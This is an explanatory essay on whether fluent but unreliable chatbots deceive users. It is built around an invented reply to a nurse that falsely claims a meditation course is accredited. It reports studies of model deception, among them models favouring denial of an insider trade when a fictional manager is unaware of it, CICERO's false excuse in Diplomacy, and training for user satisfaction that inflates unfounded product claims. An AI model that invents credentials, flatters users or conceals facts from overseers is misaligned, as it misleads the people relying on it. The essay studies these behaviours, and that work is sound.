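# Whether fluent but unreliable language models can deceive users who trust them, and why persuasive vagueness is hard to detect

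## What the question is and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer system that continues a given text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and hold conversations. People ask them for facts and for advice on work, faith and how to live. The replies read smoothly whether or not they are right, and those about meaning and purpose can sound wise while making few definite claims. Philosophy and psychology are as relevant as computer science to whether such text misleads people when nobody intends it to, and to how a reader could tell apparent depth from accuracy.

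In an invented exchange, a nurse asks a chatbot whether to leave her job for a meditation course. It replies: "You are at a threshold that only you can feel. What leaves you now was never yours. The course is accredited by the national board." The sentence about accreditation is false, and she could find that out in a few minutes from the board's register. The rest of the reply contains nothing she could look up. No fact about her ward, her savings or the course would count against the claim that she is at a threshold only she can feel.

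### How a chat model comes to write such a reply

Developers build a chat model in two main steps. In the first, pretraining, they run the system over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. This produces a base model, which continues a passage in the same style. It continues a recipe as a recipe, and a question about giving up a career to meditate in the way people who write about such things would.

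Some of that writing is religious. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the early chat models descend, took 60% of its training data from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a second collection of web pages and 8% from each of two collections of books, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). A crawl that broad presumably includes sermons, horoscopes and self-help pages, but their proportions are hard to determine because documentation for such collections is often missing. The proportions are clearer for smaller languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web collection covering 1,868 pairings of a language with a script, and reports that in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Researchers also seek out scripture because it exists in so many translations. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) describes one widely cited collection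 that consists mostly of the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines. English has far more secular text, so these figures show only that the training data contains a religious style that models could imitate.

Pretraining rewards a good match to the text, and a good match does not guarantee truth. One reason is obvious: people write false things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that the trouble would remain even if every training document were correct. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood from a model.) Their argument turns a language model into a judge of statements. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share it sorts wrongly is its misclassification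 rate. They then prove that

error rate of the text it writes ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ is a measure of how far the model's probabilities are off overall, and is small after ordinary pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny as well, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. So the model's errors in writing depend on how well it could sort true from false, and some facts offer nothing to sort by. No pattern in language reveals a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could escape by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a very poor model of how people write.

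Whether a small meditation course is accredited looks much like a question about someone's birthday. It has a true answer, but the surrounding text doesn't settle it. The theory hardly applies, however, to the line "What leaves you now was never yours." Kalai and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods. The chatbot's reply qualifies only because of the sentence about accreditation. Without that sentence, the reply would contain no falsehoods and would be a complete success as a continuation of spiritual writing.

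The second step trains the base model to write replies that people rate highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several replies to the same request from best to worst, and the developers trained a second system, the reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. Finally, the chat model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers have since varied this method, sometimes using another model to rate the replies.

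No one in that sequence has to establish that a reply is true. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Those preferences do overlap with truth. On tasks where a reply should contain nothing beyond the source material, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it still invented facts and missed false premises in users' questions. Raters can only mark down problems they notice, and many requests have no right answer to compare a reply with. Question answering made up 15% of the prompts used for ranking, and one of the paper's illustrative prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, which is close to the nurse's question. A rater who reads the chatbot's reply to her without checking the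 register sees a helpful detail about accreditation. For the line about what leaves her, even a diligent rater has no source to check, so the score depends on how the sentence strikes them.

Which answers raters prefer has to be measured, and surveys of the field mostly report other people's results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (a hedge is a phrase that signals doubt, such as "may") and that reward models learn the same preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer replies that agree with them. These preferences do not always lead to confident answers, however. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

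Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalize wrong answers in this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh all the others. The guesses that current scoring encourages tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been honest. This fits the accreditation sentence well enough but does not explain the threshold, which more likely comes from imitation and raters' preferences.

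### Four properties that readers run together

Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. All three of the chatbot's sentences are fluent. Felt depth is a reader's impression that a text carries some important meaning, so two readers of the same sentence can differ about it without either misreading the sentence. Specificity is how much a claim rules out. "Sometime in autumn" excludes about three-quarters of the year, while "September 30" excludes every day but one. Accuracy is whether a text's claims are true, so it applies only where the text makes a claim.

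A text can have some of these qualities without the others. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One of them, running on Meta's Llama, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The other two gave equally convincing titles, and none of the three got the title or year right. Their answers were fluent and highly specific, but wrong and not particularly deep. The line about the threshold is just as fluent, and many readers would call it deep, but it rules out so little that readers can hardly check whether it is accurate.

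The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* states that the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. Weather forecasters and witnesses often use this honestly, giving a range when they cannot give a figure. But a text can also avoid error by saying almost nothing, so a low error count is poor evidence of knowledge unless one also considers how much the text ruled out.

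Philosophers use "vague" differently from everyone else. In philosophy, a word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs would not settle it. In everyday use, "vague" means abnormally general, which is the sense that matters for the chatbot's reply. A statement that is vague in this sense is compatible with so many situations that little could show it wrong. "What leaves you now was never yours" is vague because "what" could be her salary, her colleagues, her sleep or her old idea of herself.

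A word is ambiguous, rather than vague, when it has separate meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which has two, and a speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which she meant. It also distinguishes ambiguity from lack of detail. Someone with three sisters who says she is visiting "one of my sisters" has spoken clearly but hasn't said which sister.

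The nurse's sentence is uncheckable because it adds that only she can feel the threshold, not because "threshold" is a metaphor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell on Romeo's "Juliet is the sun". Cavell thought that anyone who understands a metaphor can say what it means, for instance that Romeo's day begins with Juliet, even if the explanation trails off into "and so on". The nurse's "threshold" is easy to explain in this way, as meaning that she faces a change that would be hard to undo.

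Meaningless sentences are rarer than people suppose. The standard example is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but, on the most common view among linguists, has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* records W. V. O. Quine's complaint that this verdict was "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The chatbot's line about what leaves the nurse does not seem meaningless. It can be paraphrased in many ways, and nothing in the reply favours one paraphrase over another.

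### What "unreliable" means

In 2026, an unreliable model is one that often answers questions with known answers correctly but is sometimes wrong in the same tone. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download and run. The models answered 59.9% of clearly worded factual questions correctly, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers across the whole study were unhedged. These were not the strongest systems available, and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures don't show the best that models can do. But the problem persists with better systems and expert users. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

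The problem here is calibration, the match between how confident a system or person is and how often it is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Some models are much better calibrated than others. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. By contrast, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' own devices and found its confidence near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy. In either case the nurse sees only the wording, so a probability inside the system doesn't help her if the reply states the accreditation as flatly as it would state the capital of France.

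Being mostly right makes this worse in one respect, because readers would soon abandon a source that was always wrong. If a source has answered the nurse's questions about drug doses correctly for a year, she has some reason to trust it, and no particular reason to stop when she asks about meditation.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether a chatbot can deceive a nurse who trusts it combines three separate questions: whether its text gives her false beliefs, whether giving her those beliefs counts as deception, and whether she could tell.

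The accreditation sentence can give her a false belief because it states one. The false belief she might get from the threshold is harder to identify. She might come to think that the chatbot has some insight into her situation, or that it has given her a reason to resign. Neither thought appears in the reply, so a fact-checker going through it sentence by sentence would not find them.

Whether a language model can deceive users depends largely on whether deception requires a speaker who means to mislead, which philosophers dispute. A false belief alone does not show that the person who holds it was deceived. A misprint in a railway timetable gives passengers false beliefs, but few people would call it deceit.

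One part of the reply is much easier for her to check than the other. She can check the course's accreditation against a register in a few minutes. She can't look up the line about the threshold, which was never specific to her. She would have to notice that it has taught her nothing, at a moment when she may feel that she has learned a great deal. She could look up the course, find that the board has no record of it, and still hand in her notice because the line about the threshold felt true.

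## Whether a system without intentions can deceive

Suppose the nurse resigns, learns that the board has never heard of the course, and complains that the chatbot deceived her. Philosophers would disagree among themselves about whether she is right, and so would chatbot researchers.

### Deception as a deliberate act

She is right by the dictionary's definition, which is that to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. The sentence about accreditation did that. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that, under this definition, a white object can deceive people by looking red in a certain light. The traditional philosophical definition also requires that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally, and know or believe that it is false.

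Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say Steffi has deceived him. Many others say she has only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases.

So on the traditional definition, the nurse has to show that the chatbot aimed to make her believe in the accreditation and also believed the accreditation was false. The second condition is hard to show, because a model that fills in an accreditation as it would fill in a stranger's birthday may have no view on whether it is true. The philosopher Thomas Carson considers a weaker version, on which the deceiver need only lack the belief that the claim is true. On this version, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is sound, convinces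 Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. A guessing chatbot also has no view, but it is far from clear that it set out to convince anyone, as Michael did.

Some researchers think they can detect such an aim from behaviour. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) define deception by a model much as the tradition does, as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about which invented people could contact each other, using prompts that did not encourage lying. They looked for two patterns. The first was lopsided errors, where a model did better on puzzles whose answer was "yes" than on equally hard ones whose answer was "no", or the reverse, after correcting for any bias toward either word. The second was inconsistency, where a model got a hard puzzle wrong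 but correctly answered an easier question on which the hard one depended. They concede that neither pattern shows deception by itself, but they treat the combination as strong evidence. Both patterns increased with puzzle difficulty in most of the models.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rejects the inference. Lopsided errors could come from ordinary limits of ability. A later answer to an easier question shows only what the model favours after reading that question, and nobody has shown that the model gained anything by misleading the user. Shkolnikov illustrates the general point with an imaginary program that flips two coins. One flip determines whether it prints that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and hide this from the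 user, although nothing in the program selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system.

That standard is demanding, but experiments can partly test it. Shkolnikov had two freely downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading system that had acted on a secret tip, then measured how strongly they favoured denying it. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the fictional manager who would read the answer did not know about the tip than when she did. So something in both models responded to whether the reader could still be misled. The effect depended heavily on wording, and it shrank to 8 points in Gemma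 and 1 point in Qwen when the questions were framed negatively. Shkolnikov also found that explicit instructions to conceal added 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen compared with a motive alone, which suggests that these models did not readily work out the tactic for themselves. The source of any unprompted deception remains unclear, since the training data is full of people concealing things.

The nurse's case meets Shkolnikov's definition only if the model had information that the course was unaccredited and favoured the false sentence because she did not know better. Her transcript cannot show either. Her complaint fails on the traditional definition for lack of evidence, but that does not establish that the chatbot didn't deceive her.

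### Deception as a pattern that pays

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition avoids the question of what a model believes or wants. They argue that the important question for reducing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. One of their cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and trained to be largely honest. After a ten-minute outage, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO was trained to win, and this false story may have helped it do so, whether or not it intended to deceive.

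The definition requires deception to be systematic, so Park and colleagues exclude falsehoods that a system produces by accident, such as a single invented accreditation. Many such inventions might count if training had made the chatbot prone to inventing credentials because people liked the replies that contained them. They also count sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, and imitation, as when a model repeats the common belief that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis. Shkolnikov thinks this definition may be useful for classifying risks but is too broad for explaining behaviour. A poker program bluffs because misleading the other players improves its winnings, whereas a model can repeat a misconception because it is common in the training data, and would do so even if nobody believed it.

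Biologists can distinguish deception from accidental resemblance without referring to intentions. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory from studies of animal deception. A hoverfly has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps also avoid hoverflies, so flies with more wasp-like stripes survived to leave more offspring. Because the stripes evolved by fooling birds, biologists call them deceptive, even though the fly has no idea what it looks like. A pebble that happens to look like a beetle may also fool a bird, but it isn't deceptive in this sense because fooling birds played no part in giving it that appearance.

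Training for approval can be this kind of selection. A rater who doesn't check the register rewards the detail about accreditation because they believe it, and would have marked the same sentence down if they had checked. The effect can be large. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simulated shop, a small model's rate of positive claims about product features it had no information on increased from 20.9% to 84.5% after it was trained for user satisfaction.

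The comparison with hoverflies has limits. Raters also punish the falsehoods they catch. In pretraining there is no reader for the text to fool, so an accreditation claim that came from imitation alone is more like the pebble. The 2025 survey also describes deceptive systems as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves, and a chatbot gains nothing from the nurse's resignation. Training only preserves whatever adjustment to the model earned the high score. But a gene for stripes also benefits only by persisting, so this difference matters less than it first appears.

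The threshold line is a harder case than the accreditation example. A rater may have scored it highly because it seemed to show insight into the user, in which case a false belief earned the reward. Or the rater may have liked how it sounded without believing anything false. The score is the same either way. A developer could separate the two by telling some raters that the line would suit anyone who asks about leaving a job, and checking whether they score it lower.

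### Indifference instead of deceit

Several writers think "deception" is the wrong word and prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, and that a bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts but always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". He appears to be informing us while he is doing something else.

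Frankfurt's bullshitter still has an intention. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in the journal article the blog discusses, address this by dividing bullshit into two kinds. Hard bullshit requires an active attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and they argue that the output of systems like ChatGPT is at least soft bullshit. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

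By that standard, all three of the chatbot's sentences are soft bullshit, and the one about accreditation would be even if the course were accredited, because the label describes how a text was produced. A nurse who happened to get a true reply would have read soft bullshit without coming to believe anything false, so the label cannot be used to decide whether this nurse has grounds for complaint.

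DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, accepts that consequence and calls the problem "structural indifference", or bullshit without a bullshitter, rather than deception. In one example, a commercial model said the time in Tokyo was 3:47 PM, then apologized and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. DeVilling blames training for approval, arguing that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which indicates whether an answer is true. DeVilling does not account for the falsehoods that raters catch.

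DeVilling is more convincing about the effect of a flat, confident tone. A calibrated model that was 70% confident in each of 50 answers would get about fifteen wrong. If it worded every answer as "The answer is X", readers could not tell which ones were wrong. The accreditation sentence likewise sounds as if its writer had checked the register.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit" along with "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that all three terms are borrowed from descriptions of human minds and don't help explain why chatbots get facts wrong. The objection has some merit, since a broken thermometer can't be indifferent to the temperature if it can't care about anything. Anyone who wants to keep the term "bullshit" has to say who or what is failing to care about the truth.

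Liang and colleagues say it is the model. They attribute to it an "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes in practice, and an "effective belief", meaning how it represents reality internally. They estimate the belief from the probability the model gives each answer to a multiple-choice question, and their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the model's claims follow those probabilities. If the model gave the accreditation a low probability and told the nurse about it anyway, that would be evidence of indifference, whereas a high probability would make the sentence an honest mistake.

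Park and colleagues defend this way of talking on philosophical grounds. According to functionalism, the leading view in the philosophy of mind, a state counts as a belief because of the part it plays in producing behaviour, whatever the believer is made of. They acknowledge that other philosophers require more, such as internal representations with a particular structure. In practice, Shkolnikov's objection to later questions also applies to the multiple-choice question, because it is itself new text and the probabilities show what the model favours after reading it. The method also can't be used on the rest of the reply to the nurse, since no multiple-choice question has "What leaves you now was never yours" as its right answer.

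### Intent in the people behind the system

In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue that the intent can lie with a chatbot's designers. They grant that the chatbot itself may lack the agency that bullshitting implies, but say an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care over truth or logical consistency. On their view, a chatbot that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is behaving exactly as designed.

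Traditional definitions allow a person to deceive through a system that has no intentions. The Stanford encyclopedia notes that a person can lie through something that is not a person, for instance by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. Suppose the owner of the meditation course runs the chatbot, knows that the course has no accreditation, and has instructed the chatbot to mention one. The owner has then deceived the nurse in the fullest sense, whether or not the chatbot has a mental life.

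A company might tune its chatbot to keep people talking, learn from complaints that it invents credentials, and sell it anyway. Nobody there has any belief about this particular course, so the company is in Michael's position with the bridge, except that it may not have intended her to believe anything. "Reckless" seems a better word than "deceitful". Or the company might have tried hard to make the chatbot honest and failed, as Park and colleagues say Meta did with CICERO. Then no one has the required intent or indifference, but the users have just as many false beliefs. Looking for intent in people works well when someone is at fault, but when everyone meant well, only the functional definition can still classify the result as deception.

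### Whether spiritual language says anything false

Every definition of deception so far requires a false belief, and two of the nurse's three sentences may not have given her one. A koan is a puzzling question or exchange that a Zen teacher gives a student to work on. A prayer asks for something or gives thanks, and someone who fact-checked "Thy kingdom come" would have misunderstood it. If "What leaves you now was never yours" is language of the same sort, then it was not false and gave her no false belief, so it could not have deceived her. She could even apply "was never yours" to her guilt about short-staffed shifts and arrive at a thought that might be both true and useful.

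Part of this objection is sound. According to the encyclopedia, someone who curses, gives a command or asks a question cannot be lying, because she makes no statement. Someone who believes her statement is neither true nor false cannot be lying either. Philosophers disagree about whether a metaphor can be a lie. For example, a gardener whose tomatoes have failed says "We've got tomatoes coming out of our ears", hoping that people will think he has had a bumper crop. He is certainly trying to deceive them, but whether he is lying is disputed.

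Deceiving someone, however, does not require a statement. A man who is not a police officer can deceive people by wearing the uniform, without saying anything. A speaker who fakes an accent can deceive her listeners about herself even if everything she says is true. The line "You are at a threshold" could similarly mislead the nurse about its source. From a friend who had watched her for a year, it would be some evidence that she had changed. The system has read only one question from her, so it has no such evidence to offer. If she assumes the system knows her as a friend would, she has a false belief about it, even if the line asserts nothing definite. This is close to Frankfurt's point about the bullshitter's enterprise.

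This reply works only if the nurse forms the belief, and many readers of such lines may not. Whether they do depends partly on the setting. A Zen student knows who set the koan and what it is for, and a printed poem is meant for any reader. The nurse had asked for advice about her job, and the line came where an answer should have been, in the same tone as a statement about accreditation, so she had some reason to take it as information about herself.

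Deception also requires the belief to be false. If she had told the chatbot about months of sleepless nights, the threshold might be a fair summary of what she wrote, and her sense that the chatbot had understood something would be partly right. But the chatbot had only her question. The line can mean that she faces a big change, which is true of everyone who asks whether to resign, or it can imply that the chatbot perceives something in her. The second reading is false, and the line itself gives a reason to doubt it, because if only she can feel the threshold, the chatbot cannot know it is there.

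The reply is weaker for the line about what leaves her, which implies little about the speaker beyond general wisdom. The line might change the nurse's mood and so lead her to resign, but several philosophers hold that deception has to work through evidence. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain, and this does not count as deceiving him. Andrew would deceive Ben if he wrote a book that purported to prove it and Ben read and believed it. A sentence that moves the nurse without giving her anything like a reason is more like the operation. That hardly excuses the sentence, and G. A. Cohen's rival sense of "bullshit", text that nobody can make clear, may describe it better than any definition of deception.

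### What each verdict would change

The definitions require different evidence and lead to different remedies. To prove intent, the nurse would need the operator's instructions to the chatbot or its internal messages, and if she succeeded, she would have a person to blame. Showing functional deception would take many conversations, because one reply cannot show a pattern, and the remedy would be to change what raters reward. Regulators could also get involved. Park and colleagues want them to class AI systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". High-risk systems would face duties such as risk assessment and human oversight. Because their definition of deception includes sycophancy and the imitation of common errors, it would probably cover most general-purpose chatbots. Calling the reply bullshit requires no false belief, so it would justify asking for sources even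 when the chatbot happens to be right.

| Definition | "You are at a threshold that only you can feel" | "What leaves you now was never yours" | "The course is accredited by the national board" | What a positive verdict would call for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally causing a belief thought false | Not shown | Not shown | Only if someone knowingly planted it | Finding the person responsible |
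| Systematically causing false beliefs that serve another outcome | Perhaps, if seeming insight is what earns approval | Probably not: no definite false belief | Yes, if training for approval regularly produces such inventions | Changing what training rewards |
| Soft bullshit | Bullshit, but not thereby deceptive | Bullshit, but not thereby deceptive | Bullshit, even if true | Asking for sources and honest signs of doubt |
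| Effective intent and effective belief | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure | Bullshit, if the model gave it a low probability | Making claims follow the model's own probabilities |
| Intent in the makers | Bullshit, if they built it to impress without care for truth | Bullshit, on the same condition | Bullshit on the same condition; deception if they knew it was false | Holding the makers to account |

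## Why a vague statement gives a reader so little to catch

Of the chatbot's three sentences, only the one about accreditation could have exposed it, and nobody had to plan for the other two to be safe. This is partly a matter of elementary logic and partly a result of how readers make sense of vague sentences, usually without noticing the work they are doing.

### Saying less is safer

One claim entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. "The national board accredited the course in 2019" entails "the national board accredited the course", which entails "someone has approved the course". The shorter claims are true whenever the longest one is, and they can also be true when it is false. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, so removing detail from a claim never makes it less likely to be true and usually makes it more likely.

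The effect builds up over a long reply. If ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. But the rule only compares a claim with weaker versions of itself, so a vague claim can still be unlikely to be true. "You will lose everything this year" is vague about what you will lose and how, but it is false of nearly everyone.

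A metaphor can get the same protection from having several readings. In "What leaves you now was never yours", for example, "what" can refer to different things. Suppose a line has five readings, and each has a 40% chance of fitting a given person, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A reader who accepts whichever reading fits her is treating the line as a claim that at least one of the five is true, which says less than any single reading would.

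The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap built a measure of content on this relation in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* calls the relation the inverse range principle. The formula, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), amounts to

content in bits = log₂(1 ÷ p) = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the claim would hold anyway, before anyone has looked. Each bit halves the possibilities. A claim that is true one time in 64 carries 6 bits, because it takes six halvings to get from 64 possibilities to one. A claim that is true 99% of the time carries about 0.014 bits, so a writer would need more than 400 independent claims of that sort to match the single risky one.

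Finding p is hard. Bar-Hillel and Carnap used miniature languages in which they could count the possible worlds. With two predicates, say "nurse" and "tired", there are four kinds of person, and sixteen possible worlds depending on which of the four kinds exist. A claim that is true in exactly one of those worlds carries 4 bits. Nobody can make such a count for English. For the line about the threshold, we can roughly substitute the share of people asking about leaving a job who would find that the line fits them. If it fits 99 in 100 of them, the nurse learns almost nothing about herself from it.

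Content in this sense is separate from truth. Suppose exactly 200 people will attend an event. The encyclopedia calls the false estimate of 201 more informative, on any natural understanding of the word, than the true estimate of "between 100 and 200". Bar-Hillel and Carnap even accepted that a self-contradiction has infinite content, because it rules out everything, and called it "too informative to be true".

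The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts only true content as information. His formula scores a true claim as 1 minus the square of its distance from an exact description of the situation. The score falls to zero as a claim moves towards falsehood ("inaccuracy") or towards being true of every situation ("vacuity"). A true claim nine-tenths of the way to vacuity scores 0.19, but fact-checkers look for inaccuracy, not vacuity.

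Karl Popper made the same relation central to his philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he admired Einstein's theory for predicting that massive bodies deflect light. The physics of the day made this highly improbable, and Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict the theories of Freud and Adler, and he considered their apparent strength, the power to explain every case, a weakness. He argued that evidence for almost any theory is easy to find, so it should count only when it comes from a prediction that might have failed. When the nurse finds that the line about the threshold fits her, her evidence is of this easily found kind.

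### How far a hit should move her

Bayesian probability theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a normative framework for updating beliefs, gives a way to work out how much that evidence is worth. The numbers here are invented. Before reading the reply, the nurse gives a 10% chance to the idea that the system has real insight into her. She then reads a line that fits. If the system has insight, such a line fits 98% of people, and if it has none, the line still fits 95%. Her new probability should be

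(0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.3%

Now suppose that the reply had instead named the one colleague whose handovers she dreads, whom she had never mentioned. Give that a 90% chance if the system has insight and a 1% chance if it is guessing:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

How much a hit should persuade her depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is about 1.03 for the vague line and 90 for the specific one. She would need 71 independent vague hits to reach even odds. The error is giving a vague hit the weight of a specific one, which is easy to do when both produce the same feeling of being understood.

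With the same numbers, she will rarely catch out a system without insight if it makes the vague claim, because it will miss only 5% of the time, compared with 99% for the specific claim. If she did see a miss, her probability that the system has insight would fall from 10% to about 1% after the specific claim and about 4% after the vague one.

A specific, correct statement is good evidence of insight only if the system was unlikely to get it right without insight. It isn't good evidence if the system could have looked the information up or got it from the nurse.

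### What the reader supplies

Readers usually consider obscure writing a flaw. In *The Guru Effect*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that they make an exception for intellectual gurus, and too often judge something to be profound when they have failed to understand it. He explains this by how trust affects interpretation. When a reader can't find the point of a sentence, her opinion of the source affects whether she thinks it more likely that the sentence has no point or that she missed it.

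Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reader misses the point of a deep sentence 60% of the time and never finds a point in an empty one. If she starts out 95% sure that a sentence by this writer has a point, failing to find one should lower her confidence only to 92%. If she starts out only 30% sure because the writer is a stranger, the same failure should lower it to 20%.

Deferring to a trusted source is not irrational. PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022) quotes Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, who call this deference the Einstein effect. People accept that antibiotics can help cure pneumonia because their doctors say so, without understanding what that claim entails. Deference goes wrong when the source earned that trust on a different subject. For example, the chatbot's record on drug doses is not evidence that its statements about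 thresholds are meaningful.

Sperber adds that a population of such readers can produce runaway overappreciation, presumably because each admirer gives the next reader another reason to blame herself for not understanding. A private chat includes no other admirers, but a chatbot's general reputation may have some of the same effect.

A reader's charity also helps a vague statement succeed. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate sentences made of random buzzwords. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, they argue that vagueness combines with a generally charitable attitude towards ambiguity. That charity lets the nurse choose among the five readings. Once she has found one that fits, she may forget that she chose it and credit the chatbot with a specific, correct statement. An article on obscure writing in the magazine Skeptic suggests that people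 value what they have worked for, so a meaning she had to construct may seem more valuable to her than one the writer had spelled out.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, drawing on Spinoza, proposed that understanding a sentence already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. Psychologists associate the rival view, that people can understand a claim first and decide about it afterwards, with Descartes. Gilbert and his colleagues found that distracted people tended to believe information that the experimenters had labelled false. *Belief*, a philosophical defence of Gilbert's view, describes a version of the experiment with a fictional police report. Distracted participants recommended longer prison sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory, so the details had affected their reasoning.

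Accepting a statement may also lead people to accept what it implies. The experiments in *Illusory implications* incidentally exposed people to statements such as one saying that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. People then rated related claims, such as that the race was held during the two world wars, as more or less true depending on what the original statement implied. Familiarity alone would not explain this. If looser language has the same effect, a nurse who takes in "only you can feel" might more readily believe that her colleagues' doubts are irrelevant.

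Gilbert's account has a serious problem. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the original experiments with claims that varied in plausibility, and the bias towards truth did not hold for implausible ones. Participants seemed to register those as false from the start. Distracted people may also stay undecided and guess from context when an experimenter demands an answer. Either way, this is little help to the nurse, because a line that fits almost everyone is rarely implausible. Pennycook and colleagues note that the earlier work used claims with a clear meaning, such as "The heart produces all mental activity". They suggest only as a possibility that people also accept pseudo-profound lines by default.

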